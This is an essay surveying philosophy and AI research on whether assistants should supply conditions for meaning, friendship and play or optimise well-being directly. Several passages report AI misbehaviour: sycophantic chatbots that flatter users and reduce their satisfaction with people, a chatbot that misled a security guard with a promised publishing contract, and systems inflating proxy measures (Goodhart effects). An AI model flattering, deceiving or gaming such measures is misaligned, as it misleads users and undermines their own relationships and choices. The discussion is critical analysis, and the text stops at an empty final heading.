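# Designing AI to support the conditions of meaning, friendship and play without targeting them

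## Meaning, friendship and play, and the conditions they depend on

Meaning, friendship and play are among the personal goods, the things that make a life good for the person living it, as distinct from what that person owes to others. An AI system can meet many ordinary wants by producing the thing wanted. A translation of a letter, for example, is no worse for having come from a machine. This often fails with personal goods. A crossword that someone else has filled in leaves its owner nothing to solve, and a friendship that a third party conducts on someone's behalf is hardly that person's own. Researchers and designers have therefore proposed AI systems that supply the conditions in which people can find meaning, make friends and play, and leave the rest to them. The proposals cover both assistants, which are general-purpose AI systems that people use for tasks, questions and conversation,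 and companions, which are AI products that people use for an ongoing personal relationship.

### Working definitions

The philosopher Susan Wolf gives a usable definition of meaning in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007). On her account, meaning arises when a person loves something worthy of love and engages with it in a positive way. For example, she stays up all night sewing her daughter's Halloween costume, or struggles with an article because she wants the argument to be sound. In neither case is her main motive her own benefit or duty. The engagement has to be active, so admiring good music from a distance is not enough. A person must be "able to do something about it or with it", Wolf writes in the 2010 book version.

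Wolf tests the definition on a thought experiment by Richard Taylor. The gods take pity on Sisyphus, condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever, and put a substance in his veins that makes him love stone rolling more than anything else. Taylor thinks this turns a wretched existence into a very good one. Wolf disagrees, because the rolling is as futile as before, and she suspects that Sisyphus must now be either deluded or duller than he was. In her view, it would not help if the stone happened to scare vultures away from a nearby village but Sisyphus neither knew nor cared. Her objection assumes that some pursuits really are worthier than others, which subjectivists about meaning deny. Wolf counts endless crosswords and sudoku as worthless, and philosophy and basketball as worthwhile. Chess is on neither list, and an assistant that had to sort its users' pastimes this way would need a standard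 that philosophers dispute. The dispute does not affect the active element of the definition, since Sisyphus is also active in Taylor's version.

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, held that friends wish each other well and that each knows of the other's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* gives a more demanding modern definition, which this section uses: a personal relationship that rests on each friend's concern for the other's welfare, for the other's sake, with some degree of intimacy. Friendship in this sense must be mutual. A person can love someone who does not love them back, but "unrequited friendship is senseless". In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely, for colleagues who have lunch together or a pair who meet only for tennis. Aristotle also recognised friendships of pleasure and of utility, though many modern philosophers regard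 these as deficient, because a person who helps a friend only to get something in return does not seem to care about the friend.

Drawing on Aristotle, the psychologist Blaine Fowers (2025) also distinguishes goals a person could in principle achieve alone, such as getting a college degree or saving for retirement, from friendship, a shared activity that nobody can pursue or obtain without others. Spending time together does not automatically produce friendship. Both people have to want that time and spend it for the sake of the friendship.

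The standard starting point for play is Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand but chooses not to. An essay in the New Statesman (2019) explains that players accept the rules because they make the goal harder to reach, so a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2026), Suits also distinguishes three kinds of goal. In chess, the first is a position on the board, a trapped king, which anyone could set up by hand and describe without mentioning a contest. The second is winning, which makes sense only within the game. The third is whatever the player wants from taking part, perhaps company or a quiet evening, which Suits places outside the game. Play is broader than games, and Suits defined it separately,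 roughly as using resources normally committed to practical purposes for an activity done for its own sake. Humming a tune to see where it goes can be play in this sense.

### States that are essentially by-products

Some of what people value in these activities becomes harder to get when they aim for it directly. The social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, described mental and social states that come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. His first example is spontaneity, because trying to be spontaneous prevents it. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, he adds sleep, forgetting, and laughter (nobody can tickle themselves), and observes that a scholar who works to earn a reputation is less likely to earn one than a scholar who works on the problem. A person may sensibly wish for such states but should be wary of trying to bring them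 about. Elster calls the temptation to try the moral fallacy of by-products. Observers commit what he calls the intellectual fallacy when they see such a state and attribute it to an action designed to produce it. His claim covers only actions motivated solely by the desire for the state, and he allows that trying sometimes works indirectly, as when a child orders someone to laugh and the order is so preposterous that the person does.

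Some personal goods are not states of this kind. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can decide to play, sit down with a willing opponent and start a game. A person can set out to learn a guitar part and learn it. Friendship lies in between. People join clubs to make friends, and this works if they eventually come to care about a particular person and stop treating that person as a means to having friends.

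Absorption in a game is closer to Elster's pattern. In *The opacity of play*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) describes "striving play", in which a player takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. A player whose larger purpose is to relax may have to forget about relaxing and think only about winning. One of his commentators, Stephanie Patridge, doubts that this happens often, and Nguyen grants that in casual play people frequently keep their larger purpose in mind. Another, Adrian Currie, imagines friends at a party playing a silly game until a rich guest offers the winner a collection of Fabergé eggs. The rules stay the same, but everyone turns serious and the game stops being fun.

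Elster's core case is a person trying to produce a state in himself, and his result does not automatically apply when a second party tries to produce that state in someone. Nobody falls asleep by resolving to, yet a sleeping pill works. The question for each good is whether it is still the same good when it comes from outside. Sleep from a pill is still sleep, but on Wolf's view, what Sisyphus gets from the injection is not meaning.

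### Conditions, outcomes and stand-in measures

Suppose a student has just moved to a city where she knows nobody. She wants friends, writes songs, and plays chess moderately well. The assistant on her phone could do quite different things for her.

An AI system could supply a condition, something that makes a good possible or more likely without being that good. A free evening and knowing where people meet are both conditions of friendship. The system could also produce an outcome, a finished result that it brings about itself. Its makers could record a stand-in measure, a quantity they treat as a sign of the good because they cannot observe the good directly.

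| Good | Condition the assistant could supply | Outcome it could produce | Stand-in it could measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning (her songs) | An explanation of a chord change she cannot work out; less time lost to paperwork | A complete song in her style | Songs finished; her answer to a survey question about purpose |
| Friendship | A list of clubs that welcome newcomers; practice for a nervous first conversation | Messages written and sent in her name; its own company, every evening | Contacts added; messages exchanged; a loneliness score |
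| Play (her chess) | An opponent of her strength; the rules of an unfamiliar variant | The winning move, during the game | Games played; her rating |

Most of the stand-in measures rise with the outcomes, whether or not the student gains the good they are meant to track. If the assistant writes the songs, the count of finished songs goes up. If it feeds her moves, her rating climbs, and if it writes her messages, she exchanges more of them. A designer who looked only at the numbers could not tell her from a student who had spent the winter writing, playing and getting to know people.

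In the friendship row, the assistant's own company needs a closer look because it can produce conversation in any quantity. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) contrasts the practically unlimited time an AI system can offer with human attention, which is scarce and may owe part of its value to that scarcity. The paper also assumes that AI systems do not really feel the emotions they simulate. If that is right, her evenings with the assistant lack the mutual concern in the definition of friendship, however pleasant they are. They might still be a condition of friendship if they gave her the confidence to go out, or an obstacle to it if they replaced going out.

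Whether something counts as a condition depends on the person and the moment. If a student loves melody and finds lyrics a chore, a draft lyric lets her get to the part she cares about. For a songwriter who cares most about the words, the same draft would take over the activity itself. In chess, explaining a missed fork is a lesson after the game but breaks the rules during it. Conditions can also be present without leading to meaning, friendship or play. Wolf mentions schools and religious programmes that require children to do a fixed number of hours of community service, and remarks that the degree to which this leads to a gratifying experience or a lasting commitment "varies widely".

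### Where an aim can sit

A target is a quantity or state toward which a selection process, such as training or planning, steers a system's choices. Saying that an assistant "aims at" friendship is ambiguous unless we know which process is steering it toward friendship.

A good such as friendship may be part of the designers' purpose, their reason for building the system. It may be part of the training objective, the score that training raises. Developers score the model's responses and adjust the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Or it may be the reason the system gives a particular response. Suppose the makers of the student's assistant hope that lonely users will find friends, but train the model on the accuracy of its answers, and the assistant lists the chess clubs near her because she asked for them. Friendship is then the designers' purpose but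 not a target of either the training or the response. If they instead scored the model by how many friends users report after six months, that number would be a target of training, even if each conversation still looked like a plain answer to a question. If the system steered her toward a certain club on a certain evening because it predicted that she would get on with another member, her friendship would be the target of that action.

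In practice, an AI system's training objective sometimes differs from its purpose. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) argues that developers often optimise AI systems for user approval, and that users consequently get affirmation that does not depend on how they treat other people. These developers may have intended to help users, even though they trained the systems to win approval. Commercial motives can also influence the purpose itself. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes measures of flourishing as the criterion of success for AI, points out that companies have a financial reason to maximise the time users spend with chatbots.

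Developers can also write a personal good into a model's training. Constitutional AI trains a model to prefer some responses over others according to written principles. One candidate principle in *C3AI* (2025) favours the response that "ensures the user has a good time", and another favours the response that helps the user to be a trustworthy friend. The first is worded to target an outcome, while the second leaves it to the user to be a friend, though it is also part of the training objective.

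People manage a similar layering of purposes without much trouble. Nguyen holds board-game evenings so that his friends will enjoy themselves, but for most of the evening he is trying to win. Now and then he notices that someone is miserable, decides not to attack that player's weak position, and goes back to playing hard. His friends' enjoyment is his reason for hosting and sometimes affects how he plays, but it isn't his reason for every move. The comparison with AI is loose because nothing in his case corresponds neatly to a training objective. Whether a model trained on a target then acts for the sake of that target is a separate question.

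### The design principles

It is debatable whether a system does better to support the conditions for well-being or to aim at well-being itself. Designers and researchers have drawn principles from the first approach that differ mainly in what the system leaves to the person.

- Opportunities instead of outcomes: the system gives people real chances to do things they have reason to value, and they decide whether to take them up.
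- Keeping options open: the system favours actions that preserve or increase a person's influence over what happens next, a quantity that researchers call empowerment.
- Help that waits to be asked: the system offers assistance only after the person requests it.
- Restraint: the system deliberately does less than it could, or less than the user asks, for the sake of the user's own goods, for instance by settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.
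- Friction: the designer leaves effort, delay or incompleteness in an interaction on purpose, or adds it.
- Protected authorship: a writing or creative tool helps in ways that keep the work the person's own, both in how it came about and in how it feels to its maker.

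## The argument for supporting conditions, and the case for aiming at well-being itself

The case for having AI systems supply conditions, and leave friendship, play and meaning to the people concerned, rests on four premises:

1. Some personal goods disappear or change when an outside agent produces them.
2. A system that pursues such a good will act on stand-ins that it can measure.
3. A system can supply the conditions of these goods without causing the same loss.
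4. It is safer to identify the conditions than to identify the goods.

If all four are true, developers should build systems that supply the conditions for these goods, and should keep the goods themselves out of the training objective and out of the system's reasons for particular responses. Opponents argue that the purpose of AI is well-being, and that developers who don't aim at it will aim at something worse.

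### The premises and the student

The first premise is easy to accept for the songwriting and chess of the student who has just moved to a new city, since a song or a winning move that came from her assistant would not be her own. *Optimising for Flourishing* makes a similar point about relationships, which involve sacrifice. For example, Alice may pick Bill up from the airport even though she dislikes driving. If an assistant ordered Bill a taxi instead, he would get home just as well, but Alice would have given up nothing for him. The research the paper cites here links willingness to sacrifice with well-being in romantic couples, so it is only indirect evidence about friends.

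In these examples the assistant does the person's part for her. An outside agent can also produce a good by arranging for the person to achieve it, as hosts often do when they plan their seating. If the assistant suggests a club evening because it expects the student to get on with another member, and the two grow to care about each other, they are friends by any ordinary definition. An objection that the suggestion was manipulative or paternalistic would not show that the friendship isn't real. The first premise therefore holds where a system replaces the person's own activity, but has little force where the system only creates the opportunity for it.

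The second premise starts from the fact that friendships take months to grow, mostly where the assistant cannot observe them. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, describes this as a credit-assignment problem. The longer the gap between a response and its effects, the harder it is to work out which response caused them, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement or perceived helpfulness. The makers of the student's assistant, for example, could count her messages tonight but would not know until spring whether she had a friend.

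Even a high score on a psychological scale may not mean that a person is doing well overall. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) sorted users of AI companions into five profiles by how much the relationship had expanded their sense of self. Users in the more expanded profiles reported more care and closeness from the relationship, but loneliness was only weakly related to profile. A developer who looked only at closeness would see steady improvement from one profile to the next. These associations do not show what would happen if a developer trained a companion on the closeness score.

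According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out when this happens. Suppose a system considers many possible plans and keeps only the fraction that scores highest on the measure, with harder selection keeping a smaller fraction. The effect on the real goal depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy between measure and goal has the heavier tail, meaning that it takes extreme values more often. If the goal has the heavier tail, harder selection still helps. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier by comparison, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected plans falls towards zero and further selection achieves nothing. In the worst case, the correlation turns negative and further selection makes results worse on the real goal.

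A count of the student's messages could easily be a bad target. A friendship can deepen only so fast, but the number of messages sent in her name can rise a hundredfold if the assistant writes them, so the plan with the highest count will probably have the assistant writing them. For a limited choice, such as picking between two wordings of a suggestion, the same count might be an adequate guide. The second premise is strongest for systems that optimise hard and can inflate the measure themselves.

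Chess is the easy case for the third premise, because the assistant only finds an opponent of the student's strength and she still makes every move herself. Skill is a harder case. It is a condition of writing songs she is happy with, but nobody can give it to her the way they could give her a free evening. She has to practise, and an assistant that does the practice pieces for her causes the loss that the argument is meant to avoid.

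Another difficulty with rehearsing a nervous first conversation is that a chatbot that agrees with everything might make the people at the club seem like hard work. *Optimising for Flourishing* describes an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which participants spent three weeks using chatbots that agreed with and flattered them to different degrees. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with in-person interaction and more likely to return to the chatbot. The main comparison was with a neutral chatbot, so the result is about agreeableness and isn't evidence against practising with a machine in general.

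The fourth premise looks plausible at first. An assistant can check that a chess club meets on Thursdays, but it has no comparable way to check whether the student has made a friend there. Mistakes about conditions also tend to do less harm, since she can ignore a club that doesn't suit her. Developers can also write automatic tests for some conditions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) instructs an AI evaluator to find assistants that fail to encourage human relationships. The evaluator first looks for signs of loneliness, withdrawal, dependence on the AI or conflict with friends and family. If it finds any, it flags an assistant that presents itself as a replacement for human connection, implies that it understands the user better than people can, approves of withdrawal, or consistently takes the user's side.

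All of this is visible in a transcript, but the test covers less than it is meant to. An assistant that changed the subject when the student mentioned loneliness would pass. If she had asked it to play her best friend, the evaluator would not count the behaviour at all, even though the worry about replacement is especially pressing there.

Choosing conditions also requires some idea of what is good for people. Designers include a list of clubs because they already have a view of how friendships start. Even an accurate list won't help a student who only makes friends through work.

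### Why aim at well-being

If clubs matter because friendships matter, someone has to check whether the clubs lead to friendships. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) includes this kind of check in an early procedure for designing AI around well-being. Designers study what well-being means in a particular setting, make it measurable, design interventions, build and test them, and then repeat the process using what they have learned. They measure well-being separately from the things that influence it. For social connectedness, for example, they would use a validated scale of social well-being and also record how often a person sees others and how good those meetings are. Meetings are a condition in the sense used here. Without the scale, a designer could increase the number of meetings without learning whether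 anyone was better off.

Three design students at Delft University of Technology tried the method, with weekly guidance from the team behind it. One designed a dating app that matches people on values and life goals as well as interests, another a recipe app that accounts for who is eating, and the third a music feature that introduces listeners to unfamiliar genres. Seventeen experts read illustrated stories about the designs and rated them moderately high for realism, benefit to well-being, appeal to companies and feasibility. These ratings are weak evidence that the method works, because the experts judged stories about imagined users and no comparison group designed for well-being without the method. They are also no evidence that the designs improved anyone's life.

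A more pressing reason to aim at well-being is that training always has some target. Scores often come from raters who compare candidate responses, which works when a rater can judge success at once, as with a summary or a piece of code. Anderson and colleagues describe a case where this fails. A user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, so scoring each turn separately doesn't penalise them, but over several weeks they can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation. The student might likewise keep asking why people from the club never write back. Even if she had free evenings and a list of clubs, the assistant's pleasant answers could help keep her from facing the reason.

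In The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo argue that people can support well-being without agreeing on what it is. People have flourished without settling on a theory of flourishing, and they widely agree on many of its ingredients, including close relationships and engaging work. Lehman and Ngo accept that a measure without autonomy could lead to systems that make people happy by reducing their agency, and they do not want measures to be direct optimisation targets. Some of their proposed measures sound much like the conditions view: whether people use AI to help with tasks they find meaningful or to automate those tasks entirely, and whether it helps them develop social skills or leaves them attached to a simulated persona. But Lehman and Ngo also hope well-being benchmarks will make developers compete, and developers who compete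 on a score are selecting for it even if it is not in the training objective.

*Optimising for Flourishing* goes further and calls flourishing a "governing objective function" for AI systems. Its proposed measure, Return on Flourishing, estimates how much a system adds to people's flourishing compared with what would have happened without it, relative to the resources, risks and forgone alternatives. The paper addresses the worry about stand-ins by using many indicators and not letting a gain on one hide a serious loss on another. An assistant that made the student feel less lonely while her human contacts dwindled would fail such a test. Several measures, each with a minimum, are harder to game than one, but a system could still exploit blind spots they share. The paper says that its weights have not been calibrated empirically, and it does not offer the measure as a "ready-made universal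 reward function".

### Well-being as a goal of post-training

Anderson and colleagues want developers to make long-term well-being a target of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. They ask each provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being. Preference training would remain the norm for coding, retrieval and similar work. The proposal centres on three tensions, which they label When, Who and How.

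The "when" tension is between immediate and long-term benefit. In current training, a response counts as a success if the user approves of it at the end of the turn. Under the new mode, developers would assess whole conversations and their later effects, such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals. Users who agreed could answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers first for evaluation, and as training signals only where they had validated them.

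"Who" concerns the tension between the individual user's interests and everyone else's. A model that satisfies the student may harm her flatmates, so Anderson and colleagues would add constraints for harms to other people. Friendship makes this tension especially awkward because it always involves a second person, and the club member the assistant would steer her towards has not opted in by switching on any mode.

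The "how" question concerns the tension between user choice and guidance. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to justify its disagreement briefly, and the user could overrule it.

Long-term effects provide very little training signal, and the paper describes three ways to compensate, in increasing order of the resources they require. The first scores single turns for features that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping someone live with ambiguity instead of resolving it too early. The second trains another model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, then uses potential-based shaping to reward each turn for the change in that prediction. Such rewards can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is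 best under the original objective, so they help to assign credit but cannot correct a wrong objective. The third compares whole conversations by how they ended, so it has to wait for the outcomes.

Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI system's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve. This supports Anderson and colleagues' claim that something is wrong with current training, but it is not evidence that the new mode they propose, and do not build, would do better. The paper's list of long-term outcomes includes better relationships, so friendship could directly become part of the training objective.

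### Positive alignment and user-authored flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ambition to all of AI development, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in their own names. The paper describes a model's possible behaviour as a landscape with attractors, which are patterns the model tends to settle into. Safety work, which the paper calls negative alignment, steers models away from bad attractors such as manipulation. On its own, it leaves them in a large "satisficing" region, where behaviour is merely "not-unsafe" and has no positive aim. Positive alignment would add attractors that correspond to human flourishing, which the paper calls a technical target.

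The criticism applies to systems in the satisficing region, which only avoid harm, such as an assistant that answered the student politely but never did her any good. It does not apply to an assistant that found her an opponent and explained a difficult chord, because supplying conditions is also a positive aim.

Parts of the paper read like a statement of the conditions view. It asks for methods that "reliably support the conditions under which humans and communities thrive", and counts an agent as successful if a user completes a task while building the skills to do it alone next time. It warns that training towards a single proxy such as happiness may distort the flourishing it is meant to serve, and rejects a static reward function for flourishing. On measurement, however, the paper holds that "positive alignment ultimately targets the user's state of being". Because long-term data are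 slow to collect, it suggests short-term proxies, including changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness. *Self-Expansion Through AI* found that users satisfied their need for relatedness through their AI companions, with little difference in how lonely they were.

Laukkonen and colleagues also require that flourishing be "user-authored", meaning that individuals and communities should decide which goals a system pursues, and may choose a system that simply follows instructions. The paper contrasts "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals.

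Positive alignment therefore agrees with the conditions view on who chooses the goal, but this leaves open who achieves it and whether the system may select its actions to bring it about. Suppose the student tells her assistant that she wants friends and authorises it to help. Under positive alignment, the assistant may treat her having friends as a target, choose its suggestions by their predicted effect on her social life, and resist a passing wish to stay at home if it conflicts with what she has said she wants in the long run. Under the conditions view, the assistant would tell her about clubs and help her prepare, but it would not make her friendships a target even if she asked.

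Her consent answers the complaint that someone else has decided how she should live. But it doesn't fix the problem of bad stand-ins, because her approval doesn't make a loneliness score more accurate. It also doesn't make her the author of a song the assistant wrote at her request.

### Two objections to the conditions view

One could object that a designer is aiming at friendship if she has an assistant list chess clubs because she hopes lonely users will make friends. A defender of the conditions view can grant this, because the argument concerns only what training rewards and what the assistant acts on. The difference between the designer's hope and the assistant's target matters when a condition is in place and the good does not follow. If the student reads the list and stays in to finish a song, an assistant whose task was to tell her about clubs has finished, but one that targets friendship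 has reason to try again, perhaps by mentioning the club while she is writing or by being duller company in the evenings.

This reply does not cover a designer who selects versions of the assistant by their outcomes. Suppose she releases four versions, asks users after six months how many friends they have made, keeps the version with the highest number, and does the same every year. She never made friendship a training objective, but she is now selecting for reported friendships, and the reports can mislead her just as they would mislead a training algorithm. Choosing among four versions once a year is weak selection, so the damage may be small. She can still check whether friendships follow and withdraw a design that harms them. But the distinction between her purpose and the system's target protects users less the more often she keeps the highest-scoring version.

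Goodhart's law applies to any measure, so a system can over-optimise conditions too. An assistant that maximised the student's free evenings might take over her shopping, errands and gig bookings, through which she could have met people. The Delft student who designed the music feature treated engagement with unfamiliar genres as a measure of personal growth, but a system could raise that measure by playing ever stranger music to someone who was learning nothing from it.

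The conditions view keeps a smaller advantage, mainly because the student can usually see the conditions for herself. If she gets too many invitations, she notices and turns them off. A system that works directly on how lonely she feels also changes the feeling she would have relied on to notice that something was missing. A weaker reason to prefer conditions is that many of them can be fully met. The student needs one suitable opponent on a Thursday, and a system that stops there has no reason to optimise further. But developers could cap a well-being target in the same way, so this argument favours modest targets of every kind.

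### Where the two views part

Supporters of both views would approve many of the same features, such as explaining a chord or declining to pose as a substitute for friends. Both can also let researchers measure well-being to find out whether a design does harm. They disagree about whether those measurements may be used in training. Anderson and colleagues would allow it once a follow-up measure has proved valid. Supporters of the conditions view think this is not enough, because a scale that tracks friendship among today's users may stop tracking it once a system strongly optimizes for high scores.

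They also disagree about what an assistant should do when the conditions are present but the good is still missing. Suppose that after six months the student has free evenings, a club and a regular opponent, but no friends. A coach trained for long-term well-being would point out the pattern, challenge her explanation of it and suggest that she try something else. An assistant built on the conditions view would look for a missing condition, offer help with it and otherwise leave the matter to her. If she had asked for a coach, the first premise would give no reason to object, since she would still have to make the friends herself. The objection has to come from the second premise, which implies that a coach trained on reported friendships might learn to press her until she reported one.

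## Affordances and capabilities: offering opportunities instead of outcomes

An assistant that offers the student opportunities does not have to press her to report a friendship, but she has to be able to use those opportunities. A list of chess clubs doesn't help someone who cannot get to any of them. Psychologists and designers use the term "affordances" for what objects allow people to do, while economists and philosophers use "capabilities" for what people are actually able to do.

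### What a thing offers and what a person can do

An affordance is an action that an object or system makes possible or easy for a particular person. The psychologist James Gibson, who coined the word, wrote in 1979 that the affordances of an environment are what it offers the animal, "either for good or ill". An adult can sit on a low wall that is too high for a toddler, so the affordance depends on both the person and the wall. Don Norman brought the word into design in the 1980s and emphasised what people perceive. People will pull a door that opens with a push if its handle looks made for pulling. Similarly, they may not notice a chatbot feature buried in a menu.

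The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use "capability" to mean a real opportunity to do or be something. They use "functionings" to mean what a person actually does and is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with voting. A woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and cannot get there lacks the capability to vote. Someone who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning. The difference matters even when two people end up in the same state, as when a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food but only the first could have eaten.

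Conversion factors determine how much a person can get out of a resource. A bicycle gives little mobility to someone who never learned to ride (a personal factor), to a woman whose society forbids women to cycle (a social factor), or to anyone without decent roads (an environmental factor).

Suppose the assistant gives the student and her flatmate the same list of chess clubs. Both can read it, tap a name and see a map, so the feature has the same affordances for both. The student has Thursday evenings free and lives near a bus stop. Her flatmate uses a wheelchair, the club is up two flights of stairs, and his manager punishes anyone who asks to swap a late shift. The list therefore gives only the student a real opportunity to play there.

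A person must also be able to combine opportunities. A poor single parent may be able to work long hours or look after the children properly, but not both. Likewise, if the student's chess club and a songwriting group both meet on Thursdays, the assistant that tells her about them has given her the opportunity to attend either, but not both. The capability for friendship also depends on other people, since she cannot make a friend at the club if everyone there already has enough friends.

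### Ferdman on affordances and human capacities

Avigail Ferdman (2024), in *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances*, starts from perfectionism, the view that people flourish by exercising their human capacities well. These include the capacities to know, create, be sociable, use the body and exercise the will. People have these capacities by nature and can develop them, whereas a capability also depends on things like money and bus routes.

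Ferdman builds on Gwen Bradford's account of flourishing, which links a capacity, an activity that uses it and a worthwhile result. A songwriter, for example, uses her capacity to create when she tries out melodies, and ends up with a song. If a machine writes an equally good song, that song adds nothing to her flourishing. Ferdman puts affordances, the actions that people's surroundings invite, at the start of this chain because people seldom think of other actions. On X, like counts encourage popular posts more than subtle conversation, so users may get less practice at conversing subtly. A chatbot that writes first drafts lets its user skip the struggle with a half-formed idea. It can also draw her into creative work, such as by raising objections to her own draft.

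On this account, failing to develop or use a capacity is worse than missing a pleasure, because the capacity can deteriorate and the wasted potential is itself bad for the person. One could object that people can use the capacity elsewhere. Someone who lets a chatbot write her reports, for example, may spend the extra time composing music. Ferdman replies that a convenient action can become standard practice across a society. If cities rebuild their streets around self-driving cars, walking gets harder even for people who never ride in one. This reply works well for streets, which everyone shares, but less well for a songwriter's private use of a chatbot. Ferdman calls her analysis of these technologies speculative, and she supports it with conceptual arguments rather than experiments.

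Under the capability approach, a student gains something from a guitar tutorial she never opens, as long as she could really use it, whereas under Ferdman's perfectionism she gains nothing until she plays. Designers who accept perfectionism therefore have a reason to care whether people take up opportunities, and so to treat exercising a capacity as an outcome.

### London and Heidari's model of assistance

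In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn the capability approach into a formal model of when an AI system benefits someone. The model has four inputs: a person's resources (x), including information and any AI system she can use; her characteristics (c), such as eyesight and skills; the conditions of her society (s); and how she uses her resources (f). Together they yield a bundle of functionings, b = f(x; s, c). At any moment, she can choose among resources and ways of using them, but her characteristics and society are fixed. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all bundles she could reach.

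London and Heidari judge these bundles by two standards. The first is a social minimum, which sets a threshold for each of the ten central capabilities on Nussbaum's list, including affiliation and play. The bundles that meet every threshold make up the person's real freedom. The second standard is her own considered life plan. Each bundle has a separate rating for each of her goals, so nobody has to measure friendship and music on a single scale. A bundle is maximal if no available alternative is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

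Suppose the student has two goals, friends and songs, and rates three ways of spending Thursday evening on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Thursday evening | Friends | Songs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in and write | 1 | 4 |
| Go to the chess club | 3 | 2 |
| Scroll through her phone | 1 | 1 |

Writing and chess are maximal because each is better than the other for one of her goals. Scrolling isn't maximal because writing is just as good for friends and better for songs.

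London and Heidari hold that an interaction with an AI system is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions. It must leave the person at least one bundle that meets every minimum threshold. And for each maximal bundle she had before, she must still have one that is at least as good for all her goals. An interaction that meets both conditions could still be wrong for another reason.

Suppose the assistant finds the student a lift home from the club, which leaves her an hour to write and raises the club evening's rating for songs to 3. She can still stay in, so by her own standards she is better off. If the assistant also committed her to the club every Thursday, with no way to cancel, that would violate the second condition, because none of her remaining options would give her a 4 for songs. A designer who added up the ratings would still approve, because the club evening totals 6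 and writing at home only 5. London and Heidari use numerical ratings only as an illustration, and do not intend developers to automate compliance with the model.

They also distinguish weak from meaningful benefit. A benefit is weak if it improves the person's options only as judged by her passing preferences. A voice-controlled speaker that saves her from picking up her phone is usually a weak benefit. A benefit is meaningful, and counts as assistance, if it improves her access to the basic capabilities or to the options that serve her life plan. One of their examples is a system that helps an older person with early cognitive decline shop and cook, and so stay independent. A more entertaining feed would give the student a weak benefit but leave every rating in the table unchanged. Formal measures of empowerment would not show this difference, because they roughly count her options.

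Interfering with someone's choice can also count as assistance, though rarely. London and Heidari adapt a case from Alan Goldman in which a traveller, absorbed in conversation, steps onto the wrong underground train and a friend pulls him off. This paternalism is justified because the friend knows which train he wants, the traveller hasn't noticed his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off is a small burden compared with going the wrong way. It would be unjustified if any of these conditions failed. An assistant in conversation with the student can nearly always tell her what it has noticed, so it will seldom be justified in overriding her choice. Several of London and Heidari's examples are restrictions people set up for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages when drunk.

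They contrast assistance with five kinds of wrong, which the student's case can illustrate.

| Wrong | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unjustified paternalism | Someone limits her options for her own good without meeting the four conditions | Her parents set the assistant to block chess on weekdays |
| Coercion | Someone threatens to make her worse off, with no right to do so | The company will delete her song drafts unless she shares her contacts |
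| Deception | Someone shapes her information so that she chooses what they prefer | The company hides the free clubs so that she joins a paid one |
| Exploitation | Someone uses her for material gain, regardless of her plans or on unfair terms | The company prolongs her evening chats to sell subscriptions |
| Domination | Someone has enough power over her choices to make them serve that person's goals, whatever her own | A political group controls what the assistant tells her and steers her to its cause |

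A worried parent or a greedy company could use coercion or deception. Paternalism and exploitation are both forms of domination, but they differ in motive because the parent wants what seems best for the child and the company wants money.

These definitions fit less well when a system misleads someone without anyone planning it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent, who never came. The offer looked like an opportunity but gave him no capability. This resembles deception, but apparently nobody wanted him to go to that meeting.

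Ji mainly objects that accounts such as London and Heidari's assume a settled life plan. The student may not know whether she wants songwriting to be a hobby or a career, and an assistant's encouragement could help decide it. Ji would therefore also judge systems by how they affect people's ability to form, test and revise their goals. London and Heidari use the freedom to revise a life plan to justify their minimum thresholds, but they hold a person's values fixed when they assess an interaction. Their assessment could therefore miss the influence of an assistant that leaves all her current options open while gradually talking her into a career in music.

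### What a designer would do differently

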